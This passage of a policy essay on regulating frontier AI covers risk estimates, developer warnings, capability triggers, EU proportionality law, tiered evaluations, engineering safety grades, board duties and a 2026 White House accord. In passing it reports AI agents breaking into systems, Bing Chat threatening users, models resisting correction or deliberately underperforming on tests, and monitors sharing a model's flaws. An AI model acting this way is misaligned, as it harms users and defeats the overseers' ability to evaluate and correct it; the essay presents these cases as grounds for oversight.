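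Their objection is a good reason to distrust Hubinger's 10 percent, but it applies equally to claims that the risk is close to zero. Sunstein also assumes that nobody knows the probability, and he recommends guarding against the worst case. He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether the threat is realistic enough to justify that without a probability estimate, and more surveys are unlikely to settle the disagreement.

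Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep the existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of current computer systems. Marginal risk is a sensible test for misuse. If a criminal can find the same instructions with a search engine, a model that repeats them adds little risk. The test is less helpful for loss of control, because ordinary software has no obvious equivalent to a system that resists correction against which to measure the added risk.

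Other sceptics worry less about how likely extinction is than about the attention it draws away from other harms. A commentator in Talking Points Memo calls predictions of extinction "a big distraction" because people end up arguing about how a language model could make a deadly pathogen without laboratory staff, and neglect the full range of lesser disasters. He still wants regulation. He compares the present situation to handing the Manhattan Project to a few private companies, with a trillion-dollar prize for the first bomb and no safety rules.

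Researchers' priorities give this complaint some support. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 percent considered the spread of false information a cause for substantial or extreme concern, but only 46 percent felt the same about a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, just 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. As Portfolio observes, these results don't contradict the 10 percent median, because people can take an extreme risk seriously and still worry more about other things. The results also don't show that work on extreme risks comes at the expense of work on likelier ones. A duty to report serious incidents would help with both kinds of risk, but a licensing office that looked only for extinction risks might well take staff and money from other work.

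### What a developer's warning proves

People rarely say damaging things about their own products unless they believe them. American courts use similar reasoning to accept some second-hand statements that they would normally exclude, because the statements went against the speaker's own interest. A warning from Anthropic deserves extra weight for the same reason if it hurts Anthropic.

Warning that AI is dangerous may not hurt the company that makes it. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before his company's stock market flotation, and Axios reports that many people took it for either a blunder or "fear marketing". A product that could end the world must be powerful, and that appeals to investors. Quartz described an essay that Amodei published in January 2026 as partly a "positioning statement". Some political and technology leaders suspect the companies of seeking rules that would entrench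 their dominance, according to the Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind has encouraged people to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her salary.

Marketing can't explain all the warnings. Coxon, for example, gave up his job. Chivers (2026) recalls in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016. Anthropic didn't exist until 2021. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that many experts who signed the 2023 statement on extinction were independent of the industry.

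A warning is evidence of danger only if the speaker would be more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't. Suppose a regulator thinks a danger has a 2 percent chance of being real, and that an executive would be three times as likely to warn of it if it were real than if it weren't. The warning should then raise the regulator's odds from 2:98 to 6:98, a probability of about 6 percent. If the executive would give the warning either way because it attracts investors, the regulator's estimate should stay at 2 percent. Proof of a selfish motive can therefore make a warning worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the danger less likely than it seemed before the warning.

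Ten such warnings should move the regulator's estimate much less than ten independent ones, which would raise it from 2 percent to above 99 percent. People at the same few companies read the same arguments and persuade one another, and people who already fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety. Palisade Research, a non-profit that filmed interviews with 22 current and former laboratory employees, admits that it found them through its own contacts and that safety teams are overrepresented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

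Hubinger wrote in his post that Anthropic still lacks a plan for aligning superintelligence, and that its work is not clearly leading to one. That statement is more useful than his 10 percent estimate, because nobody has a track record in forecasting extinction, whereas he leads the team that would be working on such a plan. The statement is also embarrassing for his employer, and an outside examiner could check it. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 likewise point to weak control, though they came nowhere near civilisation-scale harm. The developers' testimony is therefore better evidence that they can't yet show how they would control superintelligence than evidence for any particular chance of catastrophe.

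### The consistency argument

Many people skip these difficulties and argue that if a company says its product might kill everyone, it should accept binding law. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, made a similar argument in September 2026. As Dima (2026) reports in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie*, she said that if the people developing the technology are clear about it, Europe should be too.

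A company that has warned the United Nations about a risk to humanity can't credibly tell a legislature that a safety bill addresses an imaginary problem. But the legislature still needs grounds beyond that warning for thinking the problem is real, particularly if the bill would also bind companies that never issued one.

Even someone who claims the risk is serious may have reasons not to stop work or support a particular law. Amodei can reply that he already supports binding rules for everyone, and that stopping alone would hand the lead to less careful rivals. Irving doubts the second point. According to SMARTmania, he told Reuters that companies exaggerate how far they face a pure coordination problem and that they could stop unilaterally. Someone might also believe in the danger but think that a particular law would make it worse. In the AI Impacts survey, 34 percent of researchers favoured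 slower global progress and 34 percent favoured faster, so many of those who saw a serious risk evidently did not want to slow down.

If lawmakers relied heavily on the consistency argument, they would also give companies a reason to keep quiet about risks, because a developer that never mentioned extinction could not be accused of inconsistency. That would leave regulators worse off, since they depend on insiders to tell them what is happening with unreleased models.

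### Acting without agreed probabilities

Experts can disagree widely about a risk and still agree on some measures against it. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's estimates for 2030 of the chance that a tenth of humanity dies range from 0.08 percent with slow progress to 1 percent with rapid progress. At the earlier value of $1 million per life, those deaths would be a loss of $800 trillion, so the expected harm is $640 billion in the slow case and $8 trillion in the rapid one.

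Oversight that cost $100 billion over those years would have to remove about 16 percent of the risk to be worthwhile in the slow case, but little more than 1 percent in the rapid case. People could reasonably disagree about whether a licensing system would remove 16 percent. A disclosure rule that cost $1 billion would only have to remove about 0.16 percent, even in the slow case. Cheap measures can therefore be worthwhile on almost anyone's estimate, provided they have some effect, but whether expensive ones are worthwhile depends on whose estimate the regulator believes.

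Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science*, that evidence should inform policy and that policy should help to produce evidence. They recommend that policymakers look for ways to produce evidence faster where experts disagree about a category of risk. Stanford HAI, a research institute that promoted the paper, also wants policymakers to help scientists reach a consensus. It suggests starting from the international scientific report on AI safety, for which almost 100 experts were nominated through a process involving 30 countries. The latest edition came out in February 2026.

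In an earlier article, published in 2024, Bommasani and his co-authors took a firmer position, writing that the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard if policymakers wanted "highly committal policy". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, used similar language when he vetoed SB 1047 that year, saying that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

Casper and colleagues reply that setting too high a standard of evidence prevents that evidence from appearing. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. No rule required it to, and outsiders couldn't learn from the incident. Casper and colleagues also warn that a good safety record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and engineers discounted the warnings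 partly because of those successes.

They suspect that some calls for evidence are meant to cause delay. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They also point out that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors, including a vice president at Meta, had industry affiliations that it didn't disclose. That complaint is fair, but it has the same limits as the marketing charge against Anthropic. The authors' interests are a reason to check their argument, which could still be right.

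The two camps agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both want governments to gather evidence actively, and Casper and colleagues list 15 policies for doing so. Among the stronger measures, neither camp has much reason to oppose compulsory disclosure, which mostly produces information. Their dispute is about approvals, stop orders and bans. Demanding strong evidence for these measures is reasonable as long as test results and near misses count. If only evidence of the harm itself counts, no government could act in time against a civilisation-scale risk.

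### Rules triggered by evidence

A trigger rule sets a requirement that applies if a model has a specified capability, which lets people postpone the argument about probability. For example, if tests showed that a model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen, the developer would have to keep it from the public until an authority approved its safeguards. Bommasani and his co-authors asked for something similar in 2024, a blueprint that would match policy responses to different conditions in society.

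To work, the rule needs a defined capability, a test for it, someone with the authority to declare that a model has passed the threshold, and a response prepared in advance. The rule is politically attractive because people who disagree about the risk can still agree to it. Sceptics expect no model to pass the threshold, so they think the rule will impose little burden, while people who expect a model to pass it soon get a binding commitment.

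Tests are one weak point because they can miss an ability that a model has. A developer might discover a dangerous ability only after using the model internally for weeks. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told the Associated Press that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful, because it is harder to understand why they do what they do.

A more basic problem is that oversight takes time to build. Suppose a government needs three years to pass a law, hire specialists and build secure testing facilities, but the dangerous capability arrives in eighteen months. The response will be eighteen months late if the government starts today, and three years late if it waits until the capability arrives. In general, if a capability will arrive at time T and the response takes L to build, work has to begin by T − L, on whatever evidence exists then.

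Nobody knows T. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved from 2059 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. A government that had planned its institutions around the first forecast would have lost twelve years of preparation time. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In July 2026, more than 1,250 AI researchers signed an open letter saying that the world lacks "the technical and governance tools" to slow frontier progress deliberately, according to Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*. If they are right, a slowdown required by a trigger could not currently be carried out.

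Governments can sometimes move faster than this. On 12 June 2026, the United States used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to two already released Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts had just given only a 25 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an initial release on safety grounds by 2028.

One remedy is to use two triggers. Modest evidence, such as steady improvement on tests of dangerous skills, would be enough to start building an authority, and stronger evidence would allow the authority to restrict a model. The early trigger creates what Sunstein calls an option, and a false alarm at that stage wastes some salaries and equipment without delaying any useful product. The later trigger can meet the higher standard that Bommasani and his co-authors want for committal policy. Both triggers would have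 to be set in law, because a company can change a trigger it sets for itself, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to halt development.

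## Proportionality in law and in safety engineering

Almost everyone in the debate over AI wants "proportionate" rules, which is easy to agree on because the word has two meanings. In European law, the principle of legal proportionality limits the state to measures that restrict people no more than their purpose requires. Safety engineers use the word for protection that becomes stricter as the possible harm grows, a practice called the graded approach, which requires a company to do more when more harm is possible.

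Legal and engineering proportionality usually lead to the same decision. Under both, a nuclear reactor needs thicker walls than a dentist's X-ray machine. But suppose a licence and a compulsory audit would reduce the risk from a frontier model by the same amount. Under legal proportionality, the state should in principle choose the audit, because it restricts the developer less. This holds whether the model might crash a website or end civilisation, but someone who looked only at severity could easily choose the licence.

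### The European test

European Union law requires public measures to be suitable, necessary and balanced. The UK Supreme Court explained the test in *Lumsdon* (2015), a dispute about a scheme for assessing barristers in criminal cases, while Britain was still in the Union. A measure is suitable if it can achieve its aim, and necessary if no less onerous method would achieve it equally well. It is balanced if its burdens are not out of proportion to its benefits, although the EU's Court of Justice often leaves out this last condition unless a party raises it.

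Businesses challenged a European Union ban on certain hormones in livestock farming. In *FEDESA and Others* (1990), the Court of Justice held that a ban on an economic activity must be appropriate and necessary for a legitimate aim. Legislators must choose the least onerous of the appropriate measures, and that measure's disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aim.

The businesses lost on every point. They argued that nobody could enforce the ban and that it would create a black market. The court replied that inspectors had other ways to detect the hormones, and that allowing only some of them would also require costly checks. The businesses also argued that better information for consumers would be enough. The court replied that, given the needs of public health, information could not remove the trade barriers created by different national rules. It also thought the aims important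 enough to justify heavy losses for some traders.

The UK Supreme Court has explained that judges usually strike down EU legislation involving political or economic choices and complex assessments only if it is "manifestly inappropriate". They don't apply the "least onerous" condition literally, and they judge a forecast by the information available when the legislators made it. A law restricting AI would therefore not become unlawful merely because AI later turned out to be safe. National governments generally face stricter scrutiny when their rules interfere with free movement between member states. American courts have no general proportionality test for business regulation, and usually uphold a law that has some rational basis.

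### A frontier licence under the test

Suppose the Union required a licence to train any model above a certain level of capability, with conditions on testing and security.

The licence would be suitable if it could reduce the risk of civilisation-scale harm, even without eliminating it. To do that, the licensing authority would need to tell safer developers from more dangerous ones. It might be unable to predict whether a model will stay under control, but it could check whether the developer protects the model from theft and restricts what the model can do during internal use. Some developers might move abroad to avoid the licence, but this objection resembles the black-market argument in the hormone case and would probably fail for similar reasons unless most developers left.

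Necessity is harder to show, because the obvious alternative is a compulsory audit backed by a power to stop a developer that fails it. The European Union's *Directive 2006/123/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) lets member states require authorisation for a service only if a milder measure would not work, in particular because an inspection afterwards would come too late. The directive does not restrict the Union's own legislature, but its reasoning applies well to AI.

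The argument that a licence is necessary is strongest for training a model and for publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Once weights are published, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them, so a later inspection comes too late. If control is lost during training, even approval before release would come too late. The argument is weaker for models that stay on the developer's servers. The developer can withdraw such a model when an inspector finds a fault, so an audit and a stop order may work as well as a licence against many kinds of misuse.

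Severity matters most when a court weighs burdens against benefits. A licence that delayed products and cost billions could still pass that test if it removed a real part of a civilisation-scale risk. But severity does little to establish the other two conditions, that a licence would work and that an audit would not work equally well.

The procedure would also have to be fair. In a case about food supplements, the Court of Justice required authorisation procedures to finish within a reasonable time and let applicants challenge a refusal in court. An authority could refuse only after a full risk assessment based on the most reliable science available. A frontier developer could argue that nobody can fully assess the risk from its next model, so no authority could lawfully refuse it a licence. Legislators would need to address this argument in advance, for example by requiring the developer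 to supply the evidence.

With those provisions, an EU-wide licence would probably survive a legal challenge, though one introduced by a single member state might be more vulnerable. A ruling upholding the licence would show only that it was a defensible choice, because the judges would not have considered whether it was the best one.

### Precaution and its limits

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) addresses health and environmental risks that scientists can't yet measure. It separates the decision whether to act from the choice of measure. The first is political, since it depends on how much risk a society will accept, and sometimes the right answer is to do nothing. Druzin and colleagues leave governments less freedom, because they derive a duty to act from the precautionary principle and the human right to life.

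Once authorities decide to act, the Commission wants them to choose measures proportionate to their intended level of protection and consistent with their treatment of similar risks. They should also examine the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, and review the measures as the science develops. The Commission does not expect zero risk, and it accepts that a total ban may be excessive for some risks but the only possible response to others.

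Authorities may also make a producer supply the evidence. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, consumers must show that a product is dangerous in most cases, but medicines, pesticides and food additives are exceptions, and authorities can add others case by case. Frontier AI is a natural candidate for such an exception because developers know far more about their models than the public does. However, no developer can prove the absence of a danger that nobody knows how to measure. A law that demanded such proof would in effect be a ban, and a court should judge its burdens as those of a ban.

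Precautionary measures also require some evidence. In 2002, European judges ruled on challenges by the drug companies Pfizer and Alpharma to bans on antibiotics in animal feed. The case note *Precautionary principle* reports their holding that authorities did not need conclusive proof of a risk, but could not act on "mere conjecture". For AI, a test in which a model evades its developer's controls would help meet this standard. An employee's estimate of the chance of extinction probably would not be enough by itself.

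*Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) compared 15 European laws and rulings by the severity of the harm, the strength of the evidence and the action taken. It found that legislators followed the European Commission's guidance inconsistently, while judges more reliably required plausible evidence of a hazard. It also cites a review of 88 alleged false alarms, mostly from the United States and Europe, which concluded that four were false alarms and the rest were either real risks or still undecided. Some of the undecided cases could still turn out to be false alarms.

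### How much testing to require

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, but the regulator still has to decide how much testing it can lawfully demand. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to decide. The article, published in *Science* in February, reports the findings of European AI Office workshops. Both lead authors work for that office but wrote in a personal capacity.

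The starting point is the information that an evaluation provides about a risk. A suitable evaluation has to be realistic, so it should include complications that a real attacker would face, such as incomplete information. It also has to be sensitive to changes in a model's performance, which rules out tests that every model passes or every model fails. It should be specific to the risk and rigorous enough for its results to be valid and reliable.

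They weigh this information against the burden on the developer. That burden consists of the work, computing power and time needed to build and run the evaluation, and any intrusion into the business, for instance if evaluators need access to sensitive parts of a model or have to interrupt its service.

An evaluation is necessary if no other provides at least as much information for less burden. Suppose three evaluations take one, three and ten weeks, and score 30, 60 and 80 for information. Each is necessary for the level of information it provides. A fourth that took four weeks and scored 55 would be unnecessary, because the three-week evaluation is quicker and more informative. The first three form a Pareto frontier, which means that no available option is more informative than one of them without taking longer, or quicker without being less informative. To satisfy the third condition,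 balance, the regulator has to choose a point on this frontier.

Mougan and colleagues apply the method to a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing evaluations:

| Evaluation | What it tells the regulator | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Points the model to code in which researchers have planted flaws, so failure is informative but success is only a weak sign of danger | Low, with simple setup and cheap runs |
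| BountyBench | Resembles the work of security experts and covers more stages of an attack, so evaluators can see how a model fails | Higher, with several systems to set up and coordinate |
| CyberGym | Covers a larger and more varied set of flaws from discovery to exploitation, with stronger statistics | Apparently the highest |

None of HonestCyberEval, BountyBench and CyberGym makes the others redundant, so a regulator could test in tiers, requiring HonestCyberEval first and either of the other two only if there were signs of higher risk. If 100 models each took a one-week screening test and 20 went on to a ten-week test, testing would take 300 weeks in total, compared with 1,000 if every model took the long test.

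That saving is worthwhile only if the screening test rarely clears a dangerous model. Such a model might fail the test, and so be cleared, because evaluators gave it poor tools or because it deliberately performed below its ability. Mougan and colleagues partly allow for this by treating only unambiguous failure as reassuring, and they give considerable weight to continuing until evaluators are confident in their risk estimate. Tiered testing would also save little on the strongest models. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 would presumably have passed a test that told them where the flaws were.

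The two meanings of "proportionate" conflict most clearly over small companies. Mougan and colleagues would weigh the burden of an evaluation against the developer's size and capacity, which is fair to a startup. But if a startup's model were as dangerous as Google's, the graded approach would require the same protection from both. The article also lists the model's risk as a factor, and leaves regulators to balance it against the developer's size in each case. For a civilisation-scale risk, it would be better to keep the evaluation and have somebody else help pay for it.

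The article leaves much of the measurement to future research. Nobody has established how much information an evaluation must provide to be suitable, or how to decide whether two evaluations are equally effective when each reveals more about a different aspect of a risk. Researchers also need to find ways to make evaluations cheaper and less intrusive without losing information. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that even then, the choice would require a value judgement. Their method covers only which tests to require, so a regulator would still have to decide which results justify keeping a model off the market.

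### Severity grades in older industries

Aircraft designers sort possible failures by how bad their effects would be, and make the worse ones rarer. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, describes acceptable but not compulsory ways to show that a design complies with its safety rule. Engineers commonly use these orders of magnitude:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
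|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | May exceed 1 in 100,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, discomfort or some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

Engineers based the limit for each type of catastrophic failure, one per billion flight hours, on past accident rates. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faulty systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that engineers assumed a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could cause a fatal accident, so they divided the rate for faulty systems by 100.

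Besides estimating probabilities, engineers require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) states that designers usually need to combine at least two safety techniques.

Nuclear regulators grade their controls too. The International Atomic Energy Agency says the strictness of controls should match both the likelihood and the possible consequences of losing control of a radiation source. A large power reactor therefore needs emergency plans for people living nearby, while a factory that sterilises equipment with radiation may need plans only for its own site. Because likelihood counts, a terrible but nearly impossible accident does not automatically call for the strictest controls.

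Laboratories that handle microbes use four biosafety levels. At level 1, scientists can work at an open bench with microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill. At level 4, which covers viruses such as Ebola, they work in sealed cabinets or wear full-body suits with their own air supply. The level depends partly on how severe the disease is, how it spreads and whether a treatment exists. Officials can assign it without estimating how often a microbe will escape.

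Banking regulators come closest to the argument from severity. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, wants the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide to hold extra capital, currently 1 to 3.5 percent of their risk-weighted assets. It ranks them by features such as size, ties to other banks and how hard they would be to replace, and deliberately leaves out how likely each is to fail.

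The US Federal Reserve has worked out how much extra capital a large bank needs by aiming for the same expected harm from its failure as from an ordinary bank's. If the large bank's failure would do five times as much damage, the large bank should be a fifth as likely to fail. The acceptable probability of failure is therefore inversely proportional to its severity. Regulators can estimate how much capital achieves this because they have decades of records of bank losses.

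### Gross disproportion

British employers must reduce risks to their workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal interpreted similar words in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), after an underground roadway collapsed and killed a miner. It held that a mine owner could leave out a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it required was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

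The standard is stricter than Learned Hand's formula because a precaution may be omitted only if its cost exceeds its benefit by some multiple. No law fixes the multiple, but British regulators have discussed figures of up to about ten for serious risks to the public.

British law also requires the employer to justify leaving out a safety measure. Under the same rule, a frontier developer that wanted to omit a security measure would have to show that the measure was grossly disproportionate. Under legal proportionality, by contrast, the regulator has to justify demanding the measure. When the evidence is poor, the side that has to justify its position is likely to lose, so this difference could matter more for AI than the exact multiple.

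But the gross disproportion test works badly for civilisation-scale harm. If the loss of everyone alive is valued at $8,000 trillion, as earlier, and the multiple is ten, a developer would have to pay for a $1 billion precaution that reduced the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 in 80 million. Nobody could tell such a precaution from a useless one, so the test would require almost anything that might help, much as Pascal's mugger can demand almost any sum.

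Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, also treats some risks as intolerable whatever the benefits, except in unusual circumstances. For a member of the public, its guideline limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year from an activity. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade implies a roughly 1 in 100 chance of death each year for everyone on Earth, about a hundred times that limit. His estimate is a personal judgement, whereas the guideline is meant to be applied to a proper risk assessment. Still, if the head of safety at a chemical plant gave that figure, the regulator would normally want a convincing reason to think it was wrong before letting the plant run.

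### Targets that nobody could verify

A government could easily copy the severity grades. It might put models that can't help anyone do serious harm in the lowest grade and those that might escape human control in the highest. In 2023, Anthropic loosely modelled its AI safety levels on the biosafety levels. A government could also add a numerical target, such as a probability of catastrophe below one in a million per model, but developers would have no way to show that they had met it.

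By a statistical rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To demonstrate a rate of one in a billion per hour by testing alone, an aircraft maker would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. An AI developer would need 3 million models without a catastrophe to show in the same way that it had met a target of one in a million per model.

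Aircraft makers avoid this problem by calculating the risk from the failure rates of parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The calculation requires measured failure rates and good reason to think that one failure won't cause or accompany the other.

AI developers lack reliable failure rates for loss of control. They can count how often a model misbehaves in a test, but it may behave differently after release or when it has more power. Their safeguards may also fail together. If one copy of a model monitors another, both can have the same flaw, and a capable agent, unlike a worn pump, might look for a way around each safeguard in turn.

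Aviation's treatment of software is a more useful precedent. Software doesn't wear out like a mechanical part, so engineers generally don't give it a failure rate. Instead, DO-178C, the industry's main software standard, requires a more demanding development process as the possible harm grows. Software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure has to meet 71 objectives, compared with 26 for software whose failure would have only minor effects.

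An AI regulator could likewise require more careful work on more dangerous models without naming a probability. But much of the confidence in aviation software comes from tracing each piece of code to a written requirement, and nobody can do this for the billions of learned numbers in a frontier model. The same amount of work would therefore provide less assurance. The rule against single failures is easier to apply to AI. An inspector can check that preventing a disaster doesn't depend on a single safeguard, although it is harder to check that the others would work if the first one failed.

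In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that governments start mostly with broad principles, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, and make them more specific as knowledge improves. Their advice rests on seven assumptions, including that nobody yet understands the risks well, that many safety practices are still new, that developers' incentives differ from the public interest and that regulators have limited expertise. In the meantime, they want regulators and outside bodies to watch closely how developers apply the principles, and governments to urgently build up regulators' expertise.

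Broad principles cost more to enforce than specific rules and leave developers less sure of what the law requires, which could make a refusal harder to defend under legal proportionality. But a developer could easily meet a numerical target on paper by choosing assumptions that put its model below the limit. Estimates of the danger from the particle collider that started up in 2000 varied enormously with their assumptions, and an AI developer would have at least as much freedom in choosing its own.

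## Company boards, internal controls and audits

If a developer can choose the assumptions behind its own safety claims, somebody else has to check them. In an ordinary company, the board of directors does this with help from internal controls and auditors. The third premise of the argument from severity is that such tools are not enough for a civilisation-scale risk. Boards and audits are a good place to start testing this premise because the American government has chosen them as its main response to the dangers of frontier AI.

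### What directors must do about deadly risks

Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law determines what their directors owe to shareholders. Delaware's courts almost never punish directors for a decision that turns out badly, but they can hold them liable for failing to pay attention. In the *Caremark* case (1996), Chancellor William Allen wrote that a board must try in good faith to set up a system that tells it whether the company is obeying the law. The state's Supreme Court later explained that directors breach this duty if they never set up such a system, or set one up and then knowingly ignore it. Allen thought that few claims in company law would be harder to win than one for breach of this duty.

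*Marchand v Barnhill* (2019) made such claims somewhat easier. Ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the board's minutes showed no discussion of them. The directors pointed out that the company had food-safety manuals and that inspectors visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court replied that neither kept the board informed, and it let the lawsuit go ahead. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, yet the board had no committee for it, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report problems.

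Two years later a Delaware judge, Morgan Zurn, applied the same reasoning to Boeing, whose 737 MAX had crashed twice, killing 346 people. Zurn found that shareholders had plausibly alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and that after the first crash the directors accepted the managers' assurances that the aircraft was safe. Neither case reached a trial. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

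These rulings make it fairly clear that a frontier developer's board should, at a minimum, have a committee responsible for dangerous capabilities, discuss them on a schedule and make sure staff warnings reach the board. Anthropic's directors could hardly claim to be unaware of such risks. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the company's leaked prospectus for investors warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

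Directors' duty to oversee risk is mostly about procedure. A board that hears every warning, debates it in good faith and releases the model anyway has probably done what Delaware law requires. The duty is strongest where a company has broken some other law. In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in software from SolarWinds, which sent it to as many as 18,000 customers. Shareholders sued, and in 2022 a Delaware judge accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the business but dismissed the case, partly because they had not shown that the directors let the company break the law. Directors of an AI developer could make the same defence wherever no statute covers the danger. A law on catastrophic AI risk would therefore strengthen oversight by boards as well as regulators, because directors would have to monitor whether the company complied with it.

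### Whose losses the directors count

The case was only about harm to Boeing and its shareholders. Zurn acknowledged that it might seem callous, after so many deaths, to treat them as "another set of victims". The settlement money went to Boeing, and the families of the dead had to bring their own claims.

A duty to the company makes sense when most of the harm from a mistake falls on the company, but much less sense for a civilisation-scale risk. Suppose that a developer is worth $2 trillion, roughly the valuation that Anthropic's prospectus reportedly indicated, and that a catastrophe would cost the $8,000 trillion assumed earlier. Shareholders can lose at most $2 trillion on their shares, or 0.025 percent of that cost. If a $1 billion precaution would cut the probability of the catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, it would be worth $80 billion to everyone together but only $20 million to the company,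 so a director who thought only of the share price would reject it.

Directors and shareholders would die in an extinction like everyone else, so they have a personal reason for care that the share price doesn't reflect. That reason is weaker if they expect a rival to build the same system a few months later. Many shareholders also invest across the whole economy through pension and index funds, and would lose far more from a catastrophe than their stake in one developer. In *McRitchie v Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that the company's directors should consider losses to shareholders' other investments. The Delaware court dismissed the claim because directors owe duties to shareholders only as investors in that company, and need not protect the rest of their portfolios.

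Directors have a lot of freedom to be cautious. Delaware's courts would rarely second-guess a decision to delay a model for safety reasons. At a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, directors must also weigh the interests of people the company affects, but those people cannot sue if the directors do this badly. Only shareholders can sue, and they generally need to own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

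When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that its directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding questions of safety and security. A committee of its non-profit parent can also halt the release of a model. These are about as strong as a board's powers can get on paper, and it took the attorney general's leverage over the restructuring to secure them.

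A board's formal powers may still fail in a crisis. OpenAI's earlier board, which owed its duty to a charitable mission, dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The episode suggests that a board has trouble overruling a chief executive whom the staff and investors support. It is little evidence of how the board would have handled a specific danger, because the board never claimed that it was preventing one.

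### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its core is four "layers of controls and audits", which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep the model from hacking into other systems.
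2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to an analysis in the National Law Review, it has no penalties for a breach, no federal agency to supervise compliance, no standard for auditors' independence and no requirement to publish their reports. The accord also does not name the auditors.

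A former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) criticises the accord's wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. CFIUS negotiates binding agreements with companies when a foreign investment might threaten national security, and by law those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The official points out that the accord's signatories only "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could prove that a company had broken such a promise. The word "will" appears only where the companies undertake to meet regularly about standards. The signatories are a little firmer in the closing lines, where they say their companies are committed to the controls and audits.

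That sentence could matter in court. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat a broken public commitment as deception. The FTC would need to show that a company had said something definite and untrue, and it would be hard to prove that internal controls were not "robust". The FTC would also have to choose to bring a case. Its chairman co-leads the White House task force on AI, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026), and that task force is now helping the signatories carry out the accord.

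The commitments became more specific on 3 December 2026, when the task force met the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January. This is progress because anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor, although the auditors are due a month before the standards.

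### The defence that the accord copies proven practice

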